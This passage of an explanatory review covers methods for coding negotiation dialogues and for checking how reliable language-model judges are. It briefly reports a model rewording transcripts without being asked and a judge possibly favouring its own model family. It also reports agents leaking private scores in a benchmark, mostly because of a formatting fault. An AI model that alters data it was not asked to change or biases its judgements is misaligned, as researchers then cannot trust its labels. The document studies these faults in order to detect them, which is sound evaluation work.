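- **Repeat offer:** an exact repeat of an earlier price.
- **Push:** an overt attempt to bring the other side's offer closer to the speaker's.
- **Comparison:** a reference to other houses or outside considerations.
- **Allowance:** moving one's own offer towards the other side's.
- **End:** accepting an offer.

Two coders both labelled 24 of the transcripts. Their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. Because a turn could have several labels, the researchers used a version of alpha that allows for partly overlapping sets of labels.

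Talking helped both sides, even though only the price was at stake. People who could talk reached a deal 97% of the time, compared with 90% for people who could exchange only numbers, and the average price was almost the same. A researcher who looked only at pushes and allowances might conclude that the speakers were just competing for shares of a fixed sum.

### Interests, rights and power

The schemes above were designed mainly for coding talk between people making deals. In a dispute, the parties' existing relationship has gone wrong, and they argue about who is to blame. Ury, Brett and Goldberg proposed in 1988 that people in disputes appeal to interests (what each side needs), rights (who is right under some rule or norm) or power (who can hurt whom). Brett, Shapiro and Lytle used this division in 1998 to define categories for coding what people say.

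Kwon and colleagues applied the categories to dialogues from *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025). The full collection has 4,061 participants from more than 75 countries, some of whom negotiated with GPT-4 because no human partner was available. In the scenario, a buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and says the seller sent the wrong one. The seller denies it, and each has heard that the other posted damaging reviews. They negotiate over a refund, the reviews and who should apologise. About 18% of these dialogues ended with someone walking away, compared with 3.5% in CaSiNo, although walking away cost participants part of their possible bonus.

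The definitions below come from the 2025 paper and from *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same scheme.

| Group | Label | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Proposal | A concrete idea that may resolve the conflict |
| Cooperative | Concession | A change from one's initial view in response to a proposal |
| Cooperative | Interests | A reference to either side's needs, wants or concerns |
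| Cooperative | Positive expectations | Optimism based on common goals or similarities |
| Neutral | Facts | Giving or requesting information about the situation |
| Neutral | Procedural | Remarks about the process, including introductions |
| Competitive | Power | Threats, accusations or attempts to coerce |
| Competitive | Rights | Appeals to norms, rules or fairness |
| Residual | Residual | Anything else, often apologies, thanks or "OK" |

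Kwon and colleagues labelled each combination of subject and verb separately in 248 dialogues between people. In an example from their instructions, a speaker proposes a compromise (labelled as a proposal) and then threatens to fire the listener if there isn't one (labelled as power).

Three people first labelled the dialogues themselves, but they agreed too rarely. The researchers then had them judge whether GPT-4o's labels for 25 of the dialogues were correct. Agreement on these judgements ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 on A-Kappa, a version of kappa that adjusts for unequal use of the labels. These scores aren't comparable with the 0.80 for NegotiAct, because two people who would have chosen different labels may both accept the one they are shown.

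The grouping also makes it easy to score as cooperative. Every proposal counts as cooperative, whatever it contains, and one example is a seller saying that a partial refund is the best offer available. In the 2026 paper, people relied most on facts, while the language models favoured proposals and made more concessions. These labels would tend to make the models look more cooperative than people, although Kwon and colleagues call the models' style transactional. Proposals dominated the dialogues of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which also used power often. In the 2025 simulations, 53% of Gemini's dialogues ended in a walkout, compared with 13% of the human ones.

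The two sides negotiate over apologies, among other things, so receiving one can be worth points. However, "I'm sorry" usually gets the residual label.

### One exchange, two sets of labels

Suppose A and B reach the best joint deal in the running example through the ten turns below. Turn 7 contains two thought units. One coder uses the 19-label version of NegotiAct, and another uses the categories of interests, rights and power.

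We need to group the NegotiAct labels before we can compare them. Suppose a researcher groups them according to the integrative and distributive tradition. Priorities, preferences, multi-issue offers and positive statements would count as cooperative. Positions, arguments, single-issue offers and contentious communication would count as competitive, and everything else would be neutral.

| Unit | What the party says | NegotiAct, 19 labels | Interests, rights and power |
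|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wants all of delivery to go its way | Giving positional information (competitive) | Proposal (cooperative) |
| 2 | B says the norm in the industry is to share delivery | Substantiation (competitive) | Rights (competitive) |
| 3 | A says that late deliveries would stop its production line | Substantiation (competitive) | Interests (cooperative) |
| 4 | B asks for the smallest share of delivery A could accept | Asking for positional information (competitive) | Facts (neutral) |
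| 5 | A says delivery matters more to it than price | Giving priority information (cooperative) | Interests (cooperative) |
| 6 | B asks for all of the price | Single-issue activity (competitive) | Proposal (cooperative) |
| 7a | A says they both want a long partnership | Positive statement (cooperative) | Positive expectations (cooperative) |
| 7b | A repeats that it wants all of delivery | Giving positional information (competitive) | Proposal (cooperative) |
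| 8 | B says it will sell to another customer unless A agrees today | Contentious communication (competitive) | Power (competitive) |
| 9 | A offers B all of the price in return for all of delivery | Multi-issue activity (cooperative) | Proposal (cooperative) |
| 10 | B accepts | Accepting an offer (neutral) | Residual (neutral) |

Under NegotiAct, seven of the 11 units are competitive and three are cooperative. Under the interests, rights and power scheme, seven are cooperative and two are competitive. Only six units fall in the same group under both schemes, which gives a kappa of about 0.35. Neither coder has made a mistake, so better training wouldn't improve the agreement.

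The totals also depend on how the researcher groups the NegotiAct labels. If the researcher counted positions and single-issue offers as neutral, the number of competitive units would drop from seven to three.

### Remarks with more than one reading

**Stating a position.** A's demand for all of delivery is competitive in the first column and cooperative in the second. The same words can help to build the best joint deal in the running example but only take points from B with equal weights. Coders who have the payoffs can record which situation they are in. KODIS participants divided 100 points among the issues according to what mattered to them, and Hale and colleagues calculate the room for trades as:

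integrative potential = 1 − cosine similarity of the two sides' points

The cosine similarity is 1 if both sides divide their points in the same proportions. The integrative potential is about 0.28 in the running example and 0 with equal weights.

**Giving reasons.** By mentioning its production line, A argues for its position and also tells B what it needs. Kwon and colleagues instruct coders not to use the interests label when someone wants a particular settlement but gives no reason. Adding a reason can therefore turn a demand into a cooperative remark. But reasons can also be effective pressure. Heddaya and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and Ames, who found that buyers who said they couldn't pay more had a greater influence on the seller's view of what they would pay than buyers who said the item wasn't worth more.

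Appeals to fairness are just as hard to classify. In one of the simulated disputes, the buyer proposes that both sides remove their reviews and the seller apologise, adding that this seems fair to both of them. A coder who applies the definition of rights literally would label the comment about fairness as competitive.

**Making an offer on one issue.** Negotiation researchers tend to favour offers that cover several issues because they make trades easier to see. But in the exchange above, A asks only for delivery and B only for the price, and together these demands make up the best joint deal. An offer on several issues can also be completely one-sided. A's opening offer in the threat dialogue demands everything on both issues, yet the grouping above would classify it as cooperative.

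**Warning about a real alternative.** B's remark about another customer sounds like a threat, and both coders treat it as competitive. But if the other customer exists and selling to them would be worth 60 points to B, B would be right to refuse an even split worth 50, and A would need to know this to avoid losing the deal. The remark would be more of a threat if B had no alternative and was prepared to lose everything to punish A. NegotiAct has separate codes for threats and for stressing power, but the 19-label version merges them. One of its sample sentences for substantiation warns the other side not to overlook the "potential consequences of this decision", which could easily be a veiled threat.

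**Asking a question to find a weakness.** B may ask for the smallest share of delivery A could accept, either to rule out impossible deals or to offer exactly that much. B could also ask about A's priorities, which seems friendlier, and use the answer to charge A more for delivery. The next few turns are better evidence of B's purpose than the question is. If B uses A's answer to propose a trade, the question probably helped both sides. A coder who labels each unit as it comes up can't use those later turns.

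**Politeness can raise the cooperative count when a demand hasn't changed.** At turn 7, A talks warmly about a partnership and then repeats its first demand. With thought units, the pleasantry counts as a separate cooperative unit. In the NegotiAct column, three of A's six units are cooperative. If A added a compliment to each of its other four turns, seven of its ten units would be cooperative, with no change in its offers. Zhan and colleagues describe collaborative strategies for job interviews that include communicating politely, so this problem isn't limited to the two schemes compared here. A researcher can reduce it by scoring tone separately from offers and information.

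Another option is to ask the participants. After each dispute, Hale and colleagues had them rate their own tactics and their partner's, including whether each had expressed frustration and shared preferences. Participants can report how a remark came across to them, which an outside coder can't know. But they may remember their partner more kindly if they got what they wanted, so their ratings may reflect the outcome as well as the conversation.

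### Why some codes need the private instructions

Friedman and colleagues left out the NegotiAct codes for lying, omission and extreme opening offers because a transcript doesn't contain enough information to apply them. The original scheme reserves these codes for experiments in which coders can see each negotiator's instructions.

To tell whether a statement is a lie, a coder has to know what was true and what the speaker believed. In the running example, both agents get 0 without a deal, so B would be making up its other customer. If B's instructions included another customer, the same sentence would be honest.

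Two parties can contradict each other without either one lying. Hale and colleagues gave the buyer and the seller different versions of events so that they would argue about the facts. In one dialogue, the buyer insists that the website promised a particular player's jersey, and the seller insists that it named no player. They call each other liars, though both may be repeating what they were told.

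Omissions are hard to classify because there are no words to label. In the threat dialogue, B never says that it cares more about price than delivery. A coder can't tell that B withheld this useful information without seeing B's payoff table. Even with the table, the researcher has to decide when silence is unethical, since few negotiators volunteer everything they know.

Whether an opening offer is extreme depends on what the parties could accept. In the house negotiations, some buyers made early offers as low as $170,000, which was $55,000 below the $225,000 minimum in the seller's instructions. A coder with only the transcript might see that the offer was far below the list price of $240,000, but would not know the lowest price the seller could accept. If the seller's minimum had been $165,000, the seller could have accepted the same offer.

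## How reliable automatic labels are

Labelling by hand is too slow for a study as large as Bergemann and colleagues', which had 15,000 negotiations, so researchers often use a judge model, a language model that labels the turns of a dialogue. In *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) paid less than a fifth as much for labels from language models as for labels from research assistants. Fatigue doesn't affect a judge model's labels, but the model can mislabel the same kind of remark thousands of times, and the resulting table looks no different from a correct one.

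### How a judge model labels a transcript

The researcher splits the transcript into turns, sentences or thought units, then writes a prompt that defines each label and includes examples and usually part of the surrounding conversation. The judge model returns a label for each unit. The researcher compares a sample of these labels with human labels, revises the prompt where the two differ, and runs a final test on transcripts not used in the revision.

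*LLM-Assisted Automated Deductive Coding of Dialogue Data* (2025), which used a collection of 5,676 utterances, tried models and prompts on one hand-coded set and measured the final agreement on another. Without the second set, the researchers could have chosen a prompt that fitted the quirks of the first.

The judge needs some context to interpret short replies. When B answers "price" in the question dialogue, it states a priority, but only A's question makes that clear. RSI's *How Well Can an AI Facilitator Recognize Emotions During Dispute Resolution* describes a study in which an emotion classifier found no anger in disputes that the participants had called frustrating. The researchers suspected that it failed because it classified each turn in isolation.

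Correcting a transcript before labelling it can change the labels. If a seller says "I could maybe go down to 230" and the software changes this to "I can go down to 230", a hint may be labelled as an offer. The 2025 coding study used a language model to correct the grammar and meaning of transcribed speech before labelling it, whereas Friedman and colleagues considered it a fault when Claude 2 corrected sentences without being asked.

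### From model sentences to real conversations

Friedman and colleagues set up the AI Negotiation Lab at Vanderbilt University in September 2022 to automate the coding of negotiations. They first tried 44 of the codes in NegotiAct, but that model wouldn't run, so they cut the list to 19. They then collected 770 sentences, each a clear example of one label, and tested whether language models could assign the intended label.

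| What the model had to learn from | Model | What it labelled | Correct or matching labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the labels | BERT or BART | Model sentences | about 20% |
| Further training on 527 model sentences | BERT | The other 243 | 61% |
| Definitions and model sentences in the prompt | GPT-4 | Model sentences | 86% |
| The same | Claude 1 | Model sentences | 93% |
| The same | Claude 2 | Model sentences | 96% |
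| The same | Claude 2 | 4 real transcripts | 30% |
| Five coded transcripts in the prompt | Claude 3 Opus | 70 transcripts of the same exercise | 73% |
| The same | Claude 3 Opus | 12 transcripts of two other exercises | 65% |

The team thought it might have a finished product at 96%, but the figure fell to 30% in a final check on transcripts of simulated negotiations between people. The sentences in these transcripts were halting, incomplete and ambiguous, and the human coders had used the rest of the conversation to interpret each one.

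Real transcripts in the prompt helped raise the result from 30% to 73%, but the labeling scheme also changed. The last two rows use a 13-label scheme because the team already had a large collection of transcripts coded with it. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better examples and how much from the easier scheme.

Friedman and colleagues also tested smaller changes to the prompt. The match improved when they told the model to consider who was speaking and what came before and after, and when they gave it more detailed instructions for two labels it often confused. Describing the exercise made no difference. Asking the model to explain each choice and marking up the prompt with tags each lowered the match by a few percentage points. Using more than five example transcripts also lowered it, perhaps because the prompt was nearing the model's capacity. The team tried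 five sets of example transcripts and kept the best, so the 73% may be slightly too high if they used the same transcripts to choose the set and to run the final test.

Some of the remaining mismatches were the fault of the human coders. The team gave new coders 100 mismatches, without revealing which label came from the model, and the coders preferred the model's label 68% of the time. Friedman and colleagues therefore estimate the true accuracy at 91%:

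0.73 + 0.27 × 0.68 ≈ 0.91

This estimate assumes that the model was right whenever it matched the original coders, but both could have made the same mistake. It also assumes that whenever they differed, one of the two labels was right. For the unfamiliar exercises, the estimate is 82%, which implies that the new coders preferred the model's label only about half the time.

Friedman reported at a Program on Negotiation (2025) summit that a second coding model matched human coders 75% of the time. The laboratory makes both models available to other researchers. The AI Negotiation Lab's project page, *AI for Negotiation*, describes a plan to produce more transcripts by having AI agents simulate negotiations.

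### How much agreement is enough

GPT-4 was the best of six language models that Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, tested on 35 tasks drawn from four collections of negotiations. The tasks included finding offers, labelling what each remark did and working out the other side's priorities. For labelling, the researchers used F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the real cases it finds):

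F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4 scored 0.62 without any examples, while a smaller model trained for each task scored 0.51. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 0.06. These scores average F1 over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

GPT-4 was much worse at judging how people felt. Its estimates of their satisfaction and liking for each other correlated with their own ratings at only 0.3 to 0.4 on average. It also identified details of the final deal correctly only about 65% of the time, although an expert could get nearly all of them right. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these scores reflect the method's early difficulties more than the reliability of current judges.

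A score of 73% or 0.62 is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do. Baranski and colleagues propose two conditions for treating a judge as reliable. Its labels should differ from a human team's labels no more than two human teams' labels differ from each other, and researchers should reach the same conclusions whether they use the judge's labels or the human team's.

One study tested automatic labeling on messages from three published economic experiments. Three language models coded every message five times, and the researchers took the most common answer. They also hired three research assistants to code all the messages from the same instructions. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.750 between the language models and the new assistants, and 0.682 between the new assistants and the original coders.

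The second condition also held overall. In one experiment, players were more likely to reach the efficient outcome after a message that contained a promise, and this result was statistically significant whether people or language models identified the promises. This check matters because even rare errors can distort a conclusion. If a judge missed threats only in negotiations that ended in a deal, its labels could match people's on almost every turn and still make threats look more damaging than they were.

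The language models labeled some categories poorly, which the average doesn't show. Groups of players had invented shorthand for common ideas. The research assistants understood it, but the models consistently misread it in the same way. Explaining the terms in the prompt largely solved the problem. A and B might start calling their trade "the swap", and a judge that hasn't been told what the term means could miss the offer. Baranski and colleagues therefore recommend that people always code part of the data.

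More recent models can agree closely with a person when the instructions are good. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how 60 language models respond to a pushy user, compared six model coders with its author on 198 transcripts that weren't used as examples in the instructions. Kappa was between 0.84 and 0.91. With simpler rules written in advance, the same six coders reached only 0.68 to 0.81. However, the transcripts weren't negotiations, and the reference labels came from one person, so a high kappa partly means the instructions conveyed that person's judgement.

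### Rare labels

Because threats are rare, a judge model that labels most turns correctly can still be wrong about many of the turns it flags as threats. Suppose 50 of 1,000 turns are threats, and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other turns. It would flag 45 threats and about 48 other turns, so about half of its flags would be wrong.

| | Real threats | Other turns | Total |
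|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reports a threat | 45 | about 47 | about 92 |
| Judge reports no threat | 5 | about 903 | about 908 |

The judge labels about 95% of turns correctly, but more than half of the turns it labels as threats are not threats. Its kappa is about 0.61, and its F1 for threats is 0.63. For nine in ten of its threat labels to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of the turns that are not threats.

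False alarms also blur the differences between agents. An agent that never made threats would appear to make them in 5% of its turns. If one agent really threatened twice as often as another, in 10% of turns instead of 5%, the judge would report 13.5% and about 9%. A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can correct the totals:

real rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

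For a reported rate of 9.25%, the correction gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05, or 5%. It can't identify which reported threats are real. The corrected rate will also be inaccurate if the error rates differ between agents, for example because one writes more bluntly and triggers more false alarms.

Measuring those error rates takes more human labels than a typical check provides. A random sample of 100 turns would contain about five threats, too few to distinguish a judge that catches 90% of them from one that catches 60%. The human check by Yao and colleagues contained only two threats. People could instead review all 92 flagged turns and a large sample of the others. Reviewing only the flagged turns would remove the false alarms but would not show how many threats the judge had missed.

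*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion and sycophancy in spoken conversations with AI, reports real figures much like those in the example. The judge model and the main researcher agreed on 94.7% of the sycophancy labels, but kappa was 0.64. The study also reports an adjusted kappa of 0.90, which accounts for how common the labels are. This figure is double the raw agreement, minus one, so it adds no information about the rare label. Nineteen conversations would produce the same three figures if both coders found sycophancy in one and only one coder found it in another. The study's counts of missed cases and false alarms are more useful.

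Automatic labeling can miss the cases a researcher cares about most. In one task in the 2024 test by Kwon and colleagues, GPT-4 judged how much one negotiator liked the other. Eleven of the 120 people disliked their partner, and GPT-4 identified one of them.

Repeating the labelling helps if the mistakes are random. Friedman and colleagues run their model five times, report a label only if it appears at least three times, and leave the other units for people to code. If each run in the example had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging a turn, this rule would cut the 47 false alarms to about one. But Baranski and colleagues found that extra runs added little, because the same model gave much the same answers each time. Adding other models helped slightly more, though the researchers argue that shared biases limited the benefit.

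### Testing for particular mistakes

A judge model may mistake courtesy for cooperation. In the running example, A makes the same offer at turn 5 of both dialogues, but resentfully in the threat dialogue. A's tone shouldn't matter if the labels are meant to capture how the offer affects the payoffs. One test is to write polite, neutral and rude versions of the same offer, along with a few polite threats, and check whether the labels depend on tone. Separating courtesy from offers isn't enough, though. *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025) puts greetings and emotional reactions in a catch-all category, but its category for acknowledging a partner includes accepting, rejecting and proposing trade-offs, so even perfect labels in that category wouldn't show who was cooperating.

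If the judge reads the whole transcript, the ending can affect its labels for earlier turns. The judge may read B's ultimatum at turn 4 as firm bargaining if A accepts, and as sabotage if A walks out. To test for this, a researcher can give the first four turns two different endings and check whether their labels stay the same. The strictest safeguard is to show the judge nothing after the turn it is labelling. But Friedman and colleagues got better matches when the model also considered later sentences, so hiding later turns may make the labels somewhat less accurate.

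That drawback is acceptable when the labels will be used to explain the outcome. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) found that emotions identified by language models could in some cases explain over 40% of the variation in dispute outcomes, compared with about 5% in earlier negotiation research. A judge model that was shown how each dispute ended could inflate such a figure by labeling more anger in disputes that went badly.

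Knowing which experimental group a transcript belongs to may also influence the judge. In *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of public participation in urban planning, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled sentences from the treatment and control groups in shuffled order, and two of the researchers then reviewed the labels. Shuffling prevents the order from revealing the group, although the text still might. As with the KODIS dispute labels, independent labelling by people would be a stronger check than a review.

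Another risk is that a judge may rate its own model family's phrasing as more reasonable. This matters when the same family negotiates and judges, as GPT-5.2 did in the study by Tewolde and colleagues. *Conduct Under Pressure* considers whether its coders read their own families differently, and a researcher can test for this by having judges from two families label both families' transcripts. Suppose judge X labels 60% of family X's turns cooperative and 50% of family Y's, while judge Y labels 55% of each cooperative. The gap between the families is then 10 points with judge X and zero with judge Y. Leniency alone can't explain that difference, because a lenient judge would raise both families' scores, but only human labels could show which judge is wrong.

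Finally, labels depend on the wording of the prompt. Researchers can write several versions of the prompt before seeing any results, label the same turns with each, and report how much the conclusions vary. If one agent seems more cooperative than another under only half of the versions, the difference depends too much on wording to be reliable.

### Faults in the test software

Some errors happen before the judge reads anything. The benchmark by Abdelnabi and colleagues gave each agent secret scores and used GPT-4 to detect when an agent revealed them. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, reran it with more models and found that a formatting fault caused most of the leaks recorded in their own runs. Each agent wrote private notes and then a public answer between special tags. If an agent left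 out the tags, the software showed its private notes to the other agents, so the leak was real but not necessarily a negotiating choice.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues made the software accept answers with minor formatting mistakes and replaced the GPT-4 judge with a search for words that belonged only in the private notes. The measured leak rate was then 0% for GPT-4o and 0.6% for GPT-4o mini, but still 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and 69% for Llama-3-8B. The search would miss an agent that told the others its scores in an ordinary sentence, so a rate of zero doesn't prove that an agent kept its secrets.

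The researchers found other faults that affected the benchmark's scores. If the lead negotiator failed to make a valid final proposal, the software used that negotiator's last valid one, which inflated the success rate. The evaluation also lowered the lead negotiator's minimum score by ten points in every game, although the ten-point bonus described in the instructions applied only to unanimous agreement.

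When the software can't extract any public answer, Carrasco Pollo and colleagues end the negotiation, log a failure and exclude the negotiation from the other measures. Those measures then describe only the negotiations a model completed, so readers also need the failure rate.

The negotiators' instructions also affected the results. Across 16 versions of the prompt, GPT-4o mini's rate of acceptable final deals ranged from 5% to 65%, while Qwen2.5-72B's ranged from 80% to 95%. The researchers ran only 20 games per version, so some of this variation is due to chance. But a researcher who tested only one version could easily misjudge the gap between the two models.

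Researchers can test the whole system with little effort by running invented dialogues through it. The question dialogue and the threat dialogue would work well, because anyone can check by hand what each agent offered, what it revealed and how the talks ended. If the software's output differs, the researcher can fix the software before testing a real agent.

### Counting words instead of labelling turns

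Word statistics avoid judge models altogether. Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, propose a score for how varied the language of a set of dialogues is:

CORE = E × (1 − R)^α × (1 − S)^β

E measures how evenly the dialogues are spread across clusters of similar content. It is 0 if they all fall into one cluster and 1 if they are spread evenly over the maximum number of clusters. R is the share of short word sequences that occur more than once. S is the average similarity in meaning between one utterance and the next. The exponents α and β come from the dialogues themselves. α describes how heavily the dialogues rely on their most common words, and β describes how quickly new words appear as the text gets longer.

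Suppose E is 0.8, 40% of the word sequences are repeats, the average similarity is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 0.6. The score is 0.8 × 0.6² × 0.5^0.6 ≈ 0.19. Because the three parts are multiplied, a very low value for any one pulls the score towards zero.

Pandey and colleagues paired eight small open models in every combination and generated 5,760 dialogues of ten turns each. A third of the dialogues began with an instruction to solve a puzzle together, a third with an instruction to outwit an opponent in a negotiation, and a third with an invitation to chat.

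| Type of dialogue | Average CORE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.163 | 0.158 |
| Competitive | 0.155 | 0.157 |
| Neutral | 0.247 | 0.188 |

Casual chat was more varied than cooperative or competitive dialogue, but the averages for those two differ by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is too little to tell from the score whether a particular dialogue was cooperative. Even the larger gap may have little to do with incentives, because the topic changed along with the instruction. Agents solving a puzzle often used words such as "puzzle" and "solve", while negotiators used "offer" and "price". A fairer comparison would have the agents discuss the same contract under different payoffs.

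Another problem is that the exponents would make the same amount of repetition count more heavily against cooperative dialogues than neutral ones. The average α is 2.03 for cooperative dialogues and 1.90 for neutral ones. If half the word sequences in each were repeats, the repetition part of the formula would be 0.24 for cooperative dialogues and 0.27 for neutral ones.

It is also unclear whether repetition is a bad sign. Pandey and colleagues cite research showing that people reuse each other's words to signal cooperation, yet their formula lowers the score for repetition. In the question dialogue, B repeats A's question about priorities, which helps them find the best deal. In the threat dialogue, A repeats its demand for everything. The formula would lower the score in both cases.

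Simpler word counts have similar problems. Pandey and colleagues found more words that signal agreement, and more that signal disagreement, in casual chat than in cooperative dialogues. Word statistics are more useful when researchers test them against behaviour. At the Program on Negotiation summit, Emily Hu presented software that extracts more than 160 features from a conversation. She planned to use them to predict cooperation in 376 groups playing games in which players choose whether to contribute or hold back.

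CORE can at least flag repetitive conversations. In one low-scoring example, two agents both said "same here" and exchanged the same small talk about their week. But CORE can't score a single turn, because one turn has no next utterance to compare it with and belongs to only one cluster, so E would be 0. Pandey and colleagues describe a turn-by-turn analysis, but their chart follows the score across the 30 dialogues in each set, not across the ten turns within a dialogue. It therefore can't show whether a conversation became more repetitive after a threat or less repetitive after a question.

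## Reciprocity, escalation and phases across turns

Once every turn has a label, the simplest process score is the share of turns that are cooperative, but this share doesn't depend on the order of the turns. Suppose A and B have three conversations of twelve turns each, with A taking the odd turns and B the even ones.

| Dialogue | Turns 1–6 | Turns 7–12 | Cooperative turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souring | All cooperative | All competitive | 6 of 12 |
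| Recovering | All competitive | All cooperative | 6 of 12 |
| Alternating | A cooperative, B competitive | A cooperative, B competitive | 6 of 12 |

All three dialogues score 50%, but the souring one may be about to collapse, the recovering one may be close to a deal, and in the alternating one B pressures A throughout while A keeps trying to help.

Counts of tactics are still somewhat informative. In *Talking it through*, a review of research on negotiation sequences, Adair and Loewenstein (2013) cite De Dreu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 28 studies, in which frequent integrative tactics, such as sharing information, predicted high joint gains and frequent distributive tactics predicted low ones. But counts can't show how the parties responded to each other, or whether the talks were getting better or worse.

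### How one move predicts the next

To measure responses, a researcher goes through the transcripts and records the label of each reply together with the label of the turn before it. Suppose a set of dialogues contains 200 replies:

| Previous move | Competitive reply | Cooperative reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 68 | 32 | 100 |
| Cooperative | 32 | 68 | 100 |

The chance of a competitive reply is 0.68 (68/100) after a competitive move and 0.32 (32/100) after a cooperative one. If replies didn't depend on the previous move, both of these transition probabilities would be close to 0.50, the overall rate of competitive replies. Researchers call this comparison lag-sequential analysis.

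Agents that never respond to each other could produce exactly the same table, including the difference of 0.36 that looks like reciprocity. Suppose half of the replies come from pairs of hostile agents, which compete in 80% of their turns, and half come from pairs of friendly agents, which compete in 20%, in both cases whatever the other side does.

| Pairs | Competitive replies after a competitive move | Competitive replies after a cooperative move |
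|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| Friendly | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| All | 68 of 100 | 32 of 100 |

The previous move makes no difference within either kind of pair. The combined figures suggest reciprocity only because most competitive moves, and therefore most replies to them, come from the hostile pairs. A researcher can avoid this mistake by calculating the probabilities separately for each pair of agents, but short conversations provide little data. The question dialogue has five replies, and none follows a competitive move.

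Labelling errors also distort the result. If a judge model mislabels 10% of the turns at random, a true difference of 0.36 shrinks to about 0.23. A judge that reads the previous turn for context can instead inflate the difference, by labelling a neutral reply as hostile because it follows a threat.

For the three twelve-turn dialogues, the figures are:

| Dialogue | Competitive replies after a competitive move | Competitive replies after a cooperative move | Difference |
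|---|---|---|---|
| Souring | 5 of 5 | 1 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Recovering | 5 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 0.83 |
| Alternating | 0 of 5 | 6 of 6 | −1 |

The alternating dialogue now stands out with a value of −1, but this doesn't necessarily mean that each agent responds by doing the opposite of what the other has just done. A always cooperates and B always competes, so perhaps neither is responding to the other. B never receives a competitive move, so we can't tell from the transcript how B would answer one. The souring and recovering dialogues have the same difference even though they go in opposite directions.

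### Longer chains

A Markov chain is a model in which the probabilities of the next move depend on a fixed number of earlier moves. The table of 200 replies describes a first-order chain, in which they depend only on the previous move. The table also gives the average length of a hostile stretch, which is 1/(1 − 0.68) ≈ 3.1 turns if every competitive move has a 0.68 chance of a competitive reply.

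To study how a party breaks a cycle of threats, a researcher has to look back at least two moves. Suppose A makes a threat and B answers by asking what A needs. The researcher needs to know whether A then threatens again, and whether A would have been more likely to do so if B had threatened back. A first-order chain predicts A's next move from B's question alone, so its prediction is the same whether the question came after a threat or in the middle of a friendly exchange.

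Longer chains of labels need far more data. Two labels can form four pairs and eight triples. The 19-label version of NegotiAct allows 361 pairs and 6,859 triples, but a twelve-turn dialogue contains only ten triples. Researchers therefore have to merge labels or pool dialogues, and pooling can create the false reciprocity described above.

Merging labels hides differences between kinds of response. Adair and Loewenstein distinguish three:

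| Sequence | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | The reply uses the same tactic | A says which issue matters more to it, and B does the same |
| Complementary | The reply uses a different tactic of the same type | A argues for its position, and B threatens to leave |
| Structural | An integrative tactic meets a distributive one, or the reverse | A threatens to leave, and B asks what A needs |

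A scheme with only two labels can't distinguish reciprocal sequences from complementary ones. Some schemes keep more detail by labelling every remark twice, as a response to the last turn and as a cue for the next one. If a negotiator answers a threat by saying that it has plenty of other options, the remark is both a defence against the threat and a new attack.

### Phases and turning points

Transition probabilities couldn't separate the souring dialogue from the recovering one, but dividing each dialogue into thirds does.

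| Dialogue | Cooperative, turns 1–4 | Turns 5–8 | Turns 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souring | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Recovering | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Alternating | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Each phase should contain the same number of turns from both parties. With quarters of three turns, the alternating dialogue would score 67%, 33%, 67% and 33%. The mood would appear to swing back and forth only because the extra turn in each quarter alternates between the two agents.

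Equal phases are also arbitrary, since a conversation can change direction at any turn. To find a turning point, a researcher can try every place where the dialogue could be cut in two and choose the cut that leaves each part as uniform as possible. One way to measure the mixture within a part is:

mixture = number of turns × cooperative share × competitive share

Before any cut, each of the three dialogues has a mixture of 12 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3. Cutting the souring dialogue after turn 6 reduces the total mixture to 0. The best cut in the alternating dialogue reduces it only to about 2.7, so that dialogue has no real turning point.

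A clean switch between cooperation and competition is unlikely to result from random ordering. Six cooperative and six competitive moves can come in 924 orders, and only two of them have a single switch. However, agents that tend to reciprocate produce long runs of the same kind of move even when the way they respond to each other hasn't changed. A fairer test would simulate many dialogues with the same transition probabilities as the observed one and check how often they contain an equally sharp switch.

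Even a real turning point doesn't show what caused the change. In the souring dialogue, A makes the first competitive move at turn 7, but A may have been reacting to an offer from B at turn 6 that was friendly in tone and terrible for A.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler marker, the round in which a player first defects. Five copies of a small language model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against each other. People in such games often cooperate for a while and then switch to defection, so the first defection is a natural turning point. The models followed this pattern less closely, with early defections and repeated switching, so a first defection didn't always mark a lasting change.

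### What studies of people have found

*The Negotiation Dance* (Adair and Brett, 2005) proposes that cooperative and competitive behaviour rise and fall over four stages: relational positioning, identifying the problem, generating solutions and reaching agreement. Adair and Brett studied 236 pairs of negotiators. Of these, 102 came from Russia, Japan, Hong Kong and Thailand, which they class as high-context cultures, where people convey much of their meaning indirectly. Another 89 came from Germany, Israel, Sweden and the United States, which they class as low-context, and the other 45 each combined an American with a negotiator from Hong Kong or Japan. They expected the cultures to differ in how pairs moved within and between the stages.

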